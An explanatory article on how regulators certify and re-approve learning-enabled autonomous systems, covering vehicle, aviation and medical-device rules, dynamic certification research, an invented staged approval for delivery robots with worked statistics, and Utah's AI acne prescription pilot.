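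The list mostly covers events that the system itself detects. If a car doesn't recognise a row of cones as a lane closure, it may drive through without an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a detected fault, so no entry on the list would reveal the mistake. The manufacturer also has to collect data from other sources, which may be the only way to find such mistakes.

The manufacturer must change the software's identification if an update alters a function that the regulation covers. Changes to the sensors require notice to the authority and a further assessment. The manufacturer may seek a new approval to distinguish the software on new vehicles from updates for vehicles already on the road, and the authority can agree to avoid repeating tests where possible. The rules therefore don't specify how much old evidence still counts for a retrained network. Manufacturers whose systems continue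 to learn in service must document how they process the data. The certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years.

Under the European Commission's rules, the authority verifies the manufacturer's arguments through spot checks and tests, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The manufacturer's analysis must cover mistakes and misunderstandings by remote operators, which would include an error like the one in Austin.

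### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation regulators set much stricter limits, but these apply to aircraft functions, not to the software that performs them. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must have an average probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For a hazardous failure, one step less severe, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

The guidance for large aeroplanes explains the origin of the first figure. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for serious accidents caused by all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

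Engineers can work with such limits for hardware. Pumps and circuits wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can measure, and two independent pumps rarely fail in the same hour. Software doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is there from the first flight, and two copies of the same program will fail together. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can't support a rate of 10⁻⁹.

Regulators therefore control how developers produce the software, with stricter processes for software whose errors could cause more harm. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the most critical level has 71 objectives. For example, developers must trace each piece of code to a requirement and show that their tests have exercised every part of the program. Meeting the objectives doesn't give the software a failure probability, so the safety assessment combines measured failure rates for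 hardware with a development level for software.

A neural network fits badly into this scheme. No requirement corresponds to any one of its millions of parameters. A test with a single image can cover nearly all the code that runs the taxiing network without showing how the network will respond to the next image. A network's errors also differ from ordinary software mistakes, because developers expect some to remain and can estimate how often they occur under given conditions.

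The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to fill this gap. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence, proposal 2025-07, which sets out general requirements and guidance for trustworthy systems. EASA plans a later proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, it also proposed a third edition of its concept paper on machine learning. The second edition, from 2024, already recommended that applicants choose measurements, thresholds and evaluation periods to check in service whether their design assumptions still hold. These are much like the safety indicators of UL 4600. Neither the concept paper nor the proposals are binding.

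The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE set up a joint group to write a development standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard extends the process-based approach to steps that conventional software lacks, such as choosing training data and turning a trained model into software for the aircraft. Even developers who follow this process well would still need measurements of the trained network, or a monitor that can catch its errors, to support a claim of at most one excursion in a million taxi runs.

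Under existing rules, minor changes to an approved aircraft design get a simplified approval, and major changes need a fuller assessment. Retraining a network that steers the aircraft would probably count as a major change, because it can alter the network's output on images that nobody has tested.

### Medical changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets legal limits on how often glucose sensors that can feed automatic insulin pumps may be inaccurate. When the sensor shows less than 70 mg/dL, more than 98% of readings must be within 40 mg/dL of the true value, and the manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence. If the readings are independent, this takes at least 149 low readings, all within 40 mg/dL. Because low glucose has its own limit, a sensor can't pass by being accurate only at normal levels, as it could if it were judged by average error, the measure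 used for the insulin network.

The FDA doesn't generally require safety cases for medical devices, but it recommends them for infusion pumps, including insulin pumps. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a network that improves with new data, this could mean a review after every retraining.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer avoid some of those reviews. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on plans for devices with artificial intelligence. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorised both, can make the planned changes without asking again.

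The plan has to describe each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its likely benefits and risks. For a glucose predictor, it might allow the manufacturer to retrain the network on data from more patients or to accept readings from another sensor. The plan would also specify the data, the largest permitted errors at low glucose and how to install the update. Changes can apply to every device or adapt a device to local conditions, so a plan could in principle cover adjustments for individual patients.

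The manufacturer can't use the plan to change what the device is for. For instance, an insulin controller authorised for type 1 diabetes couldn't become a treatment for another disease. If a retrained network fails the agreed test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The protection this gives depends on the test. Suppose the plan requires the predictor to meet the same 98% limit as the sensor, using 149 new low readings for each version. A network that is just too inaccurate has about a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer trains ten such networks and tests each on new readings, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter with each one. If the manufacturer reuses the same 149 readings, it could choose a network that suits those readings and performs worse on others.

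## What would a flexible certification process need?

The FDA's change control plans let a manufacturer make changes without a new review if it can describe them in advance. Some researchers want to go further and let the approval itself expand or narrow as evidence arrives.

### Permission for a use in a context

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that an approval be a list of pairs, each containing a use and a context. For the taxiing aircraft, one pair might be taxiing at 25 knots on a dry runway in daylight, and another taxiing at 10 knots at dusk. New evidence can add a pair to the list or remove one.

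The evidence comes from three stages of testing. In early-phase testing, engineers work in the laboratory with a model of the system that may still contain unknown quantities. In transitional testing, they test the real system in controlled surroundings and look for conditions in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system does its job within the permitted pairs while overseers monitor it closely, relaxing the monitoring as they learn how it behaves. Developers can return to an earlier stage at any time, and they can respond to a failure by changing the design or restricting the system's use.

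Bakirtzis and colleagues take the staged approval of new medicines as proof that a flexible certification process can work. The comparison is only partly convincing. Early trials remain evidence about a medicine as doctors extend it to new patients because its composition stays the same, whereas a learned controller may change between stages. People also join drug trials by choice, while delivery robots are tested around pedestrians who haven't been asked to take part.

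### A drone with two unknown probabilities

In the paper's example, a drone delivers packages in streets that a ground robot also uses. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. At each step it loses the connection with probability p₁ and lands where it is. It then reconnects with probability p₂ per step. If the drone and the robot end up in the same place on the ground, that counts as a crash. The requirement is

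¬Crash U Goal

which means that no crash happens before the drone reaches its goal, and that it does reach it. The designers can't predict the robot, so the model lets it move at random. A model checker then finds the best flight plan for each combination of p₁ and p₂ and calculates how often that plan succeeds.

At first the designers don't know how likely the drone is to lose its connection or to regain it. They assume that both probabilities depend on signal strength and are equal, and find that the drone then succeeds at least about 93% of the time. Assuming they are equal is generous, because a weak signal should make losses more likely and reconnection less likely. If tests show that the probabilities differ, the designers revise the model to treat them separately.

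A simpler calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the drone flies for ten steps, and that the robot reaches a grounded drone with a probability of 0.5% per step. (These figures are invented.) If p₁ and p₂ are equal, the chance of a crash never exceeds 5%. If p₁ is 0.15, the result depends heavily on p₂:

| Chance of reconnecting per step (p₂) | Chance of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
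| 0.15 | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 40% |

Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest that the certificate might require p₁ to be at most 0.15. In this simplified version, such a limit does little unless the certificate also sets a minimum for p₂.

A suburb might meet the limit while a city, with its dense concrete buildings, does not. The developer could then fit a better radio, or the city could add signal towers. The designers could also let the drone land on rooftops, which the robot can't reach. The drone crosses from roof to roof only when it can do so safely and otherwise waits. The mission then succeeds whatever the two probabilities are, so nobody has to measure them. But the waits can be very long, and the designers may have to add the battery's charge to the model.

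### Requirements that engineers can't settle alone

The drone's requirement can be written in one line of logic, but many requirements are harder to agree on. A delivery robot should be quick, but it shouldn't rush through a crowd. Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, point out that a programmer can tell a robot to avoid an obstacle, but deciding how it should behave towards a person collecting a package requires experts on people. Laws and ideas of fairness also differ between places. The paper proposes that developers work out such requirements with the people affected, keep revising them after deployment, and record each change and the reason for it.

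A robot can do exactly what its designers intended and still have faults that appear only in use. For example, it might always wait for a gap in traffic at the dropped kerb, where it blocks people in wheelchairs. More tests against the original specification would never reveal this. The certification process therefore needs someone who hears such complaints and has the authority to change the specification.

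The 2024 paper also warns that deploying a system and then monitoring it is likely to cause repeated failures. Simulation and deliberate attempts to make the system fail have to come before deployment. The scheme assumes that regulators can recognise good behaviour and enforce it. If they can't, the scheme is likely to become a checklist, according to the paper.

Dynamic certification is still a research topic. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes a project at six American universities that will explore it in shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance. The project also aims to understand how guarantees weaken outside the tested conditions.

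### Machines that monitor their own certificate

A permission limited to certain conditions is useful only if someone or something detects when those conditions no longer hold. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues proposed that the machine itself should check whether it is still within the limits of its certificate. It would carry a safety model, which engineers extract from the safety case, and a self model, which describes what each of its parts should be able to do. The machine can detect that it has left the certified limits, or is about to, and respond, but it can't recertify itself after a change.

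In one example, an unmanned aircraft must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. Its self model defines a working antenna as follows:

working ⇔ send ∧ receive

When the health monitor reports that the antenna isn't working, the safety monitor concludes that the aircraft can't send and has therefore violated the requirement. This doesn't follow, because the formula implies only that the antenna has lost at least one of its two functions, sending and receiving. Fisher and colleagues do let the aircraft's decision program investigate further. If only reception has failed, the aircraft can continue to meet the requirement. Otherwise, it may find another way to communicate or make an emergency landing. Engineers can easily introduce errors like this one when they translate a certificate into rules for a machine, and Fisher and colleagues expected to do this translation by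 hand at first.

Some faults are also much easier to detect than others. If a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10, counting its reports reveals the fault. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect, and TaxiNet's errors are of this kind.

Zheng and colleagues propose a "living specification" to make the translation easier to check. Each requirement links to its source, such as a regulation, and to the tests and monitors that depend on it. When a city changes a rule, engineers can find every monitor that still enforces the old one.

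### The terms of a staged approval

An invented example, figures included, shows the parts such a process needs. A company wants to run delivery robots on a city's pavements, and the city wants to keep them off the road. A violation is any entry into the road outside a permitted crossing. At first, an employee walks behind each robot and can stop it. Each stop the employee has to make at the kerb also counts as a violation.

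**The specification needs an owner.** The city's transport department defines what counts as a violation, and the company can't change that definition. Otherwise the company could respond to a month with many violations by deciding that a brief entry into the road doesn't count. Someone also needs to be responsible for the software, especially if another party modifies it. Under the EU's AI Act, a business whose modification produces a high-risk system may become that system's legally responsible provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

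A flexible certification process needs an explicit operating domain. The delivery robot's first permission covers one district, in daylight and on dry pavements. Without this limit, thousands of easy deliveries in quiet streets could be used as evidence that the robot is safe in the city's busiest square on a wet night. The robot must also detect when it starts to rain, because wet pavements are outside its permitted domain.

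**A declared exposure and confidence level.** The city will let the robots run without employees once it is 95% confident that they commit fewer than one violation per 1,000 deliveries. The test lasts 6,300 deliveries, and the robots pass if they commit at most two violations. A test of 3,000 deliveries without any violation would give the same confidence, but robots that commit violations at one-fifth of the limit would pass it only 55% of the time, compared with 87% for the longer test. The city fixes the length in advance but can stop the test at the third violation, because stopping then can't make unsafe robots more likely to pass.

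Ten robots make 200 deliveries a day, so the test takes about a month. They violate the safety specification twice, which puts the upper limit on the violation rate just under one per 1,000 deliveries. The city withdraws the employees in the approved conditions, and the fleet grows to 50 robots and 1,000 deliveries a day.

**A rule for updates.** The company then retrains the network that recognises kerbs. Zheng and colleagues suggest recording which evidence supports each claim and under which assumptions, so that an update invalidates only the evidence it affects. The brake tests remain valid, but the record of 6,300 deliveries doesn't, because it depends on how the network recognises kerbs. Without such a rule, the company would either credit the new network with the old network's record or have to repeat every test after a change to the robot's lights.

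The company installs the new network in ten supervised robots and keeps the old one in the others. The new network fails the test at its third violation, after 1,800 deliveries. All three violations happened in low evening sun. The company can improve the network or ask for a permission that excludes the evening, but it can't delete the three violations and count the rest as a pass. The narrower domain would need a new test, because the company would be choosing the exclusion after seeing the results.

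**Triggers for restriction or withdrawal.** If the unsupervised fleet has three violations in any day's 1,000 deliveries, the employees return the next morning. A fleet with one violation per 5,000 deliveries would set off this trigger less than once in two years, while a fleet with five per 1,000 would have an 88% chance of setting it off on the first day. An injury suspends the service at once.

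If an operator and the authorities agree in advance on what triggers a suspension, they don't have to argue about it during a safety problem. A limit on school-bus violations, agreed beforehand, would have settled Waymo's dispute with the Texas authorities over suspending its service in school districts, regardless of who was right about the software.

**Independent access to data.** The city also needs a way to find violations the company doesn't report. Suppose residents film ten robots in the road and the city finds all ten incidents in the company's log. If filmed incidents are no more likely to be logged than others, the city can be 95% confident that the log misses at most 26% of violations. If five of the ten are missing, the log is probably useless as evidence that the robots stay within the limit.

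A flexible certification process would need a defined way to add a domain, so that good performance in one domain isn't enough to get permission to operate in another. To operate at night, the company starts again with employees behind the robots. After 1,000 night deliveries without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is three per 1,000, so the employees stay.

The law sometimes allows approval for a wider domain without new evidence from that domain. Sterling and Sriram reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, planned to seek EU-wide approval for Tesla's supervised driving software. RDW's head of approvals was confident that drivers could use it safely on all Dutch roads, including Amsterdam's. According to RDW, such an approval can become valid throughout the EU if a majority of member states support it; otherwise, each country may decide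 for itself. But a vote doesn't test the software in conditions that are rare in the Netherlands, such as steep mountain roads.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that has several of these parts. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and a medical questionnaire, then prescribes acne treatment. For the pilot, the state waived the law that normally requires a licensed person to write prescriptions, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

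The domain is narrow. The app may treat adults with mild to moderate acne and choose from eight creams and gels. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists the exclusions, which include severe acne, oral medicines, pregnancy and a weakened immune system. HealthDay describes how supervision decreases:

| Patients | What doctors review |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
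| Next 400 | Every prescription, in weekly reviews after the app has issued it |
| After 500 | At least 10% of prescriptions, once a month |

If the doctors find no harmful mistake in the first 100 cases, the state can be 95% confident that the app makes such a mistake in at most 3% of cases. At 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a harmful prescription before a doctor saw it. If all 500 reviews are clean, the limit falls to 0.6%.

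Even these limits assume that later patients resemble the early ones. Suppose one applicant in 200 has a condition that rules out the prescribed medicine, and the app always misses it. There is a 61% chance that the first 100 patients include no such person. Once doctors review only a tenth of the prescriptions, they will find only about a tenth of the mistakes. If the app harmed one of the 1,000 patients it served each month, doctors would learn of a case about once every ten months, unless patients reported the harm themselves.

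"Clean" also needs a definition. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the app agreed with doctors in more than 96% of the company's internal tests. At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement would be less than 2%. Many disagreements are probably harmless, since two doctors may prefer different creams. The agreement rate that Nolla has to report to the state is therefore weak evidence of safety unless reviewers separately record which disagreements could have hurt someone.

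HealthDay reports that the stages depend on the number of patients and mentions no maximum error rate for the app. A patient count alone is a weak condition, because a bad app can also reach its hundredth patient. Two other health pilots that Utah approved at about the same time have a stronger rule that requires written approval from the regulators before they reduce human oversight.

The pilot's other safeguards are more convincing. Nolla must report harmful side effects within 24 hours, and a doctor chosen by the state licensing board oversees the reviews. The permission lasts one year and may be extended by two more. NDTV Profit notes that taking part doesn't mean the state has approved or certified the technology. It is less clear who is responsible for the prescriptions, because each one carries a clinician's name although no clinician writes it.

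### The Dutch proposal to approve the process

In a presentation to the UN vehicle forum's working group on artificial intelligence, the Netherlands suggested a different way to avoid repeated approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the presentation of 22 October 2026 proposes an "AI management system", a set of company procedures for data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation. It would complement the management systems that manufacturers already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would then not need test procedures for particular AI products or a new approval for each model update.

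This differs from earlier positions at the forum. In 2022, the representative of the vehicle manufacturers' association OICA supported the view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval also needed approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). A more recent text on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled update. The Dutch idea may still be compatible with that text if the manufacturer repeats the tests and the authority only checks the procedure behind them.

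An authority that approves a procedure needs evidence that the procedure catches bad updates, so the natural unit of exposure is the update. If a manufacturer has released 50 updates and none made its cars less safe, the share of harmful updates could still be almost 6%, even if those 50 are typical of future ones. Supporting a limit of 1% would take about 300 updates, all harmless, which is 25 years of monthly releases. Someone would also have to measure each update's effect well enough to know that it was harmless, so individual versions would still need testing under the proposal.

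According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain submitted a list of organisational risks to the same group in April 2026. The list includes testers who aren't independent of the developers, safety processes that degrade over time and poor management of changes. Any of these could undermine an AI management system that looked good at its first audit.

Regular checks after certification would help. The Dutch certificate for software update management lasts at most three years, and RDW's *Software updates* explains that the authority continues to verify compliance and can change or withdraw the certificate early. RDW has to rely partly on information from the manufacturer for these checks.

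The proposal seems reasonable for updates that can't affect a safety claim, or whose errors an unchanged monitor would catch. If a network steers the car without such a monitor, each new version should still be tested, even when the procedure is good. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, so the Dutch presentation is an early proposal and not yet a rule.

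### Objections and replies

Critics can object that flexible certification makes the public carry the risk while a company learns. Supporters can reply that any first use does this, even under a conventional approval, and that stages limit how many people are exposed. In the invented example, a robot with ten violations per 1,000 deliveries would fail its supervised test after about 300 deliveries, whereas a full fleet of such robots would enter the road ten times a day. Staging does limit the harm, but it doesn't resolve the problem of consent. Unlike Nolla's patients, who choose to use the app, pedestrians haven't chosen to be exposed to the robots. A city could at least require the company to compensate anyone its robots injure and to publish the results of each stage.

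Limits may also loosen over time, because once residents rely on the robots, a city will find it easier to raise the limit to two violations per 1,000 deliveries than to bring the employees back. The same pressures produce practical drift inside companies. An expiry date partly remedies this, because the permission ends unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. Authorities do sometimes narrow a permission. HealthDay reports that after Utah's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which an AI renewed existing prescriptions, the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

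A shortage of qualified staff is harder to overcome. If 20 companies each release an update every month and each review takes ten working days, the authority needs about eleven full-time reviewers for updates alone. It could save time by approving the test plan once, allowing any update that passes, and reviewing a random sample in detail. It could also use outside laboratories, as RDW does for some of its audits and tests. Both options still require someone at the authority who can judge whether a test plan is good.

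Companies also control most of the evidence. Nolla sends the state monthly reports, and the official in charge, Zach Boyd, says they cover "things like the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed" in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. A company can't report a side effect that it hasn't observed, and a patient who stops using the app may never mention one. The state could contact a random sample of patients itself. Faulty company data does more damage under a flexible process than in conventional approval, because the authority relies on the data for every decision instead of, usually, just once.

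### The case for keeping approvals fixed

Under a fixed approval, all the evidence concerns the same version of the controller, an advantage that better procedures can't easily reproduce. This matters most for rare and severe harm. The robots in the invented example need only a month to test a limit of one violation per 1,000 deliveries. To test a limit of one serious injury per million deliveries, 50 robots would have to run for more than eight years without causing one, and each update to the network would restart the count.

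Fixed approvals are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a version number in seconds. If three versions were in service, each with separate permissions for day, night, rain and crowded streets, the inspector would have to know which of twelve combinations applied to the robot on the pavement.

This testing delays safety improvements. Suppose the old network averages 0.4 violations per 1,000 deliveries and a new one would halve that rate. During the month that ten robots spend testing the new network, about six avoidable violations occur. If the update fixes a known and dangerous fault, a month may be too long, and the city may have to suspend the service or accept a shorter test.

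Both kinds of approval can apply to one machine. The delivery robot could have an independent kerb sensor and brakes that keep the same approved version for years while the company changes the network every month.
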